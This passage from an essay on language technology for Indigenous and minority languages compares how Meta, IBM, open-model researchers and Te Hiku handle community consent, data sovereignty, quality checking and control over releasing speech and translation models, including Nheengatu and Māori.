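Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, draw on earlier research to argue that a project can become extractive if it treats communities only as sources of data and gives them no part in the design or the benefits. Meta's approach is better than Whisper's in this respect because its speakers were paid and can use the result. They could choose what to talk about, but there is no sign that their communities had any say over the release.

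Community governance also slows data collection, as Marivate acknowledges in his 2026 survey. He bases this judgement on selected studies and his own experience in African language research, and does not measure the delay.

Marivate's main argument is that developers of large-scale projects can add languages much faster than they can find people qualified to check the output. A major test of language models in Africa covers 64 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. Human raters assessed Meta's translator in 80 language varieties, a small fraction of those it covers. Building a community's trust is slow, but a developer who skips it may release a translator without knowing whether it works.

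Checking matters most when software generates new text. If a speech recogniser transcribes an old recording wrongly, a listener can play the recording again. But a bad sentence in Tzotzil may be put on a website without any indication of its source, and later models may learn from it. The case for releasing tools at scale is therefore stronger for transcription and for translation into a large language than for software that writes in a small language.

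### Sovereignty as a product

Companies have noticed that governments and communities want control. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) worry that companies selling "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models will come to define "sovereignty" in ways that suit their products. Other critics call these offerings "sovereignty-as-a-service". First Nations in Canada had been claiming sovereignty over their data since 1998, and they meant authority over outsiders, including companies.

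Yew and colleagues compare these sales to twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land and enough power over it to undermine the host countries' authority. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies were buying a resource and AI companies say they are providing one. They worry that a service sold as a route to independence can also extract data from the buyer.

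This argument draws on history and company marketing and is mostly about states, so it doesn't show that any particular Indigenous buyer got a bad deal. A cloud service that keeps land records in New Zealand solves one problem, even if Microsoft runs it. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology the seller transfers and tracing what happens to the data. A community could ask for both in the contract, along with a plain statement of what it will be able to run when the contract ends.

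### The routes side by side

| | Meta's large-scale systems | Open translator by Carraro and colleagues | IBM and São Paulo partnership | Te Hiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 1,600 languages | Nheengatu | Nheengatu, after a first project in Guarani Mbya | Māori and New Zealand English |
| Evidence of quality | Automatic scores; some human ratings of translations | Automatic scores | Automatic scores, human ratings, classroom use | Specialists check each version; outsiders can't repeat the tests |
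| Speed | Hundreds of new languages per release | Fast once others had written the sources | Several years | Decades of building trust, then fast collection |
| Main cost | Recording, translation and very large computers | Researchers' time | Researchers, IBM's servers, donated equipment | Permanent staff, computers and public grants |
| Who can stop a release | Meta | The researchers | The researchers and IBM; communities can end the fieldwork | Te Hiku, on behalf of five iwi |
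| Withdrawal after release | Impossible for the published speech models | Impossible | IBM can switch it off | Te Hiku can switch it off |

The table leaves out upkeep, which can end any of these projects. Published weights at least survive if their developers lose interest.

A community that most wants some tool soon will prefer the two left-hand columns, and one with restricted knowledge or a bad history with researchers will prefer the right-hand column. Starting with a closed model also makes it easier for a community to change its mind, because it can publish the model years later but can't take back one it has already published. That is a good reason to start closed when people are unsure or divided, as long as somebody sets a date to reconsider.

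### Combining them

A community can adapt an open model and keep its own additions private. Keren and colleagues adapted their smallest speech recognisers to 11 languages, using five to ten hours of recordings for each. The character error rate fell from 10.4% to 2.9% for Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany, and from 23.7% to 16.4% for Nigerian Fulfulde. In six of the 11 languages, the small adapted model outperformed Meta's largest one, more than 20 times its size. The adaptation took an hour on 32 graphics processors, which a community could rent, and the finished model runs on modest hardware. Someone still has to record and transcribe the speech, though the recordings never need to leave the community's control.

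Developers could also split a shared model into parts that different groups control. Meta's earlier speech system, MMS, had a common core plus a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each language. With this design, a company could maintain the core while each community held its own adapter and decided who got a copy. Meta didn't use adapters this way, and because the core had already been trained on all the languages, withholding an adapter would weaken the model in that language without erasing what the core had learned.

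Outside money can also support local leadership. Universities in Kenya and South Africa and Data Science Nigeria lead African Next Voices, a project to record up to 20 of Africa's most widely spoken languages. The Gates Foundation supports the project, and Meta helped with it and trained models on 7,200 hours of its speech. African institutions make the decisions about recording, though universities don't necessarily represent every community whose language they record.

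A large developer could go further and ask permission before each release. Meta has already paid speakers of 206 languages to check whether it had labelled their language correctly. At the same stage, it could ask a representative body whether to include the language, and leave it out of the published models if the body refused. Some bodies wouldn't reply, just as the Nheengatu academy didn't. For those languages, the developer could release transcription first and hold back software that generates text in the language until speakers had tested it.

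The two Nheengatu projects could also help each other. The smaller open model has 600 million weights, or about 2.4 gigabytes at 32 bits each, so it should fit on an ordinary laptop. The village classrooms could try it without sending students' sentences to IBM, and the teachers' corrections would provide some of the judgement it lacks. It would probably need fine-tuning first, because its training data mixes several spellings and the teachers in Tabocal dos Pereira want their own.
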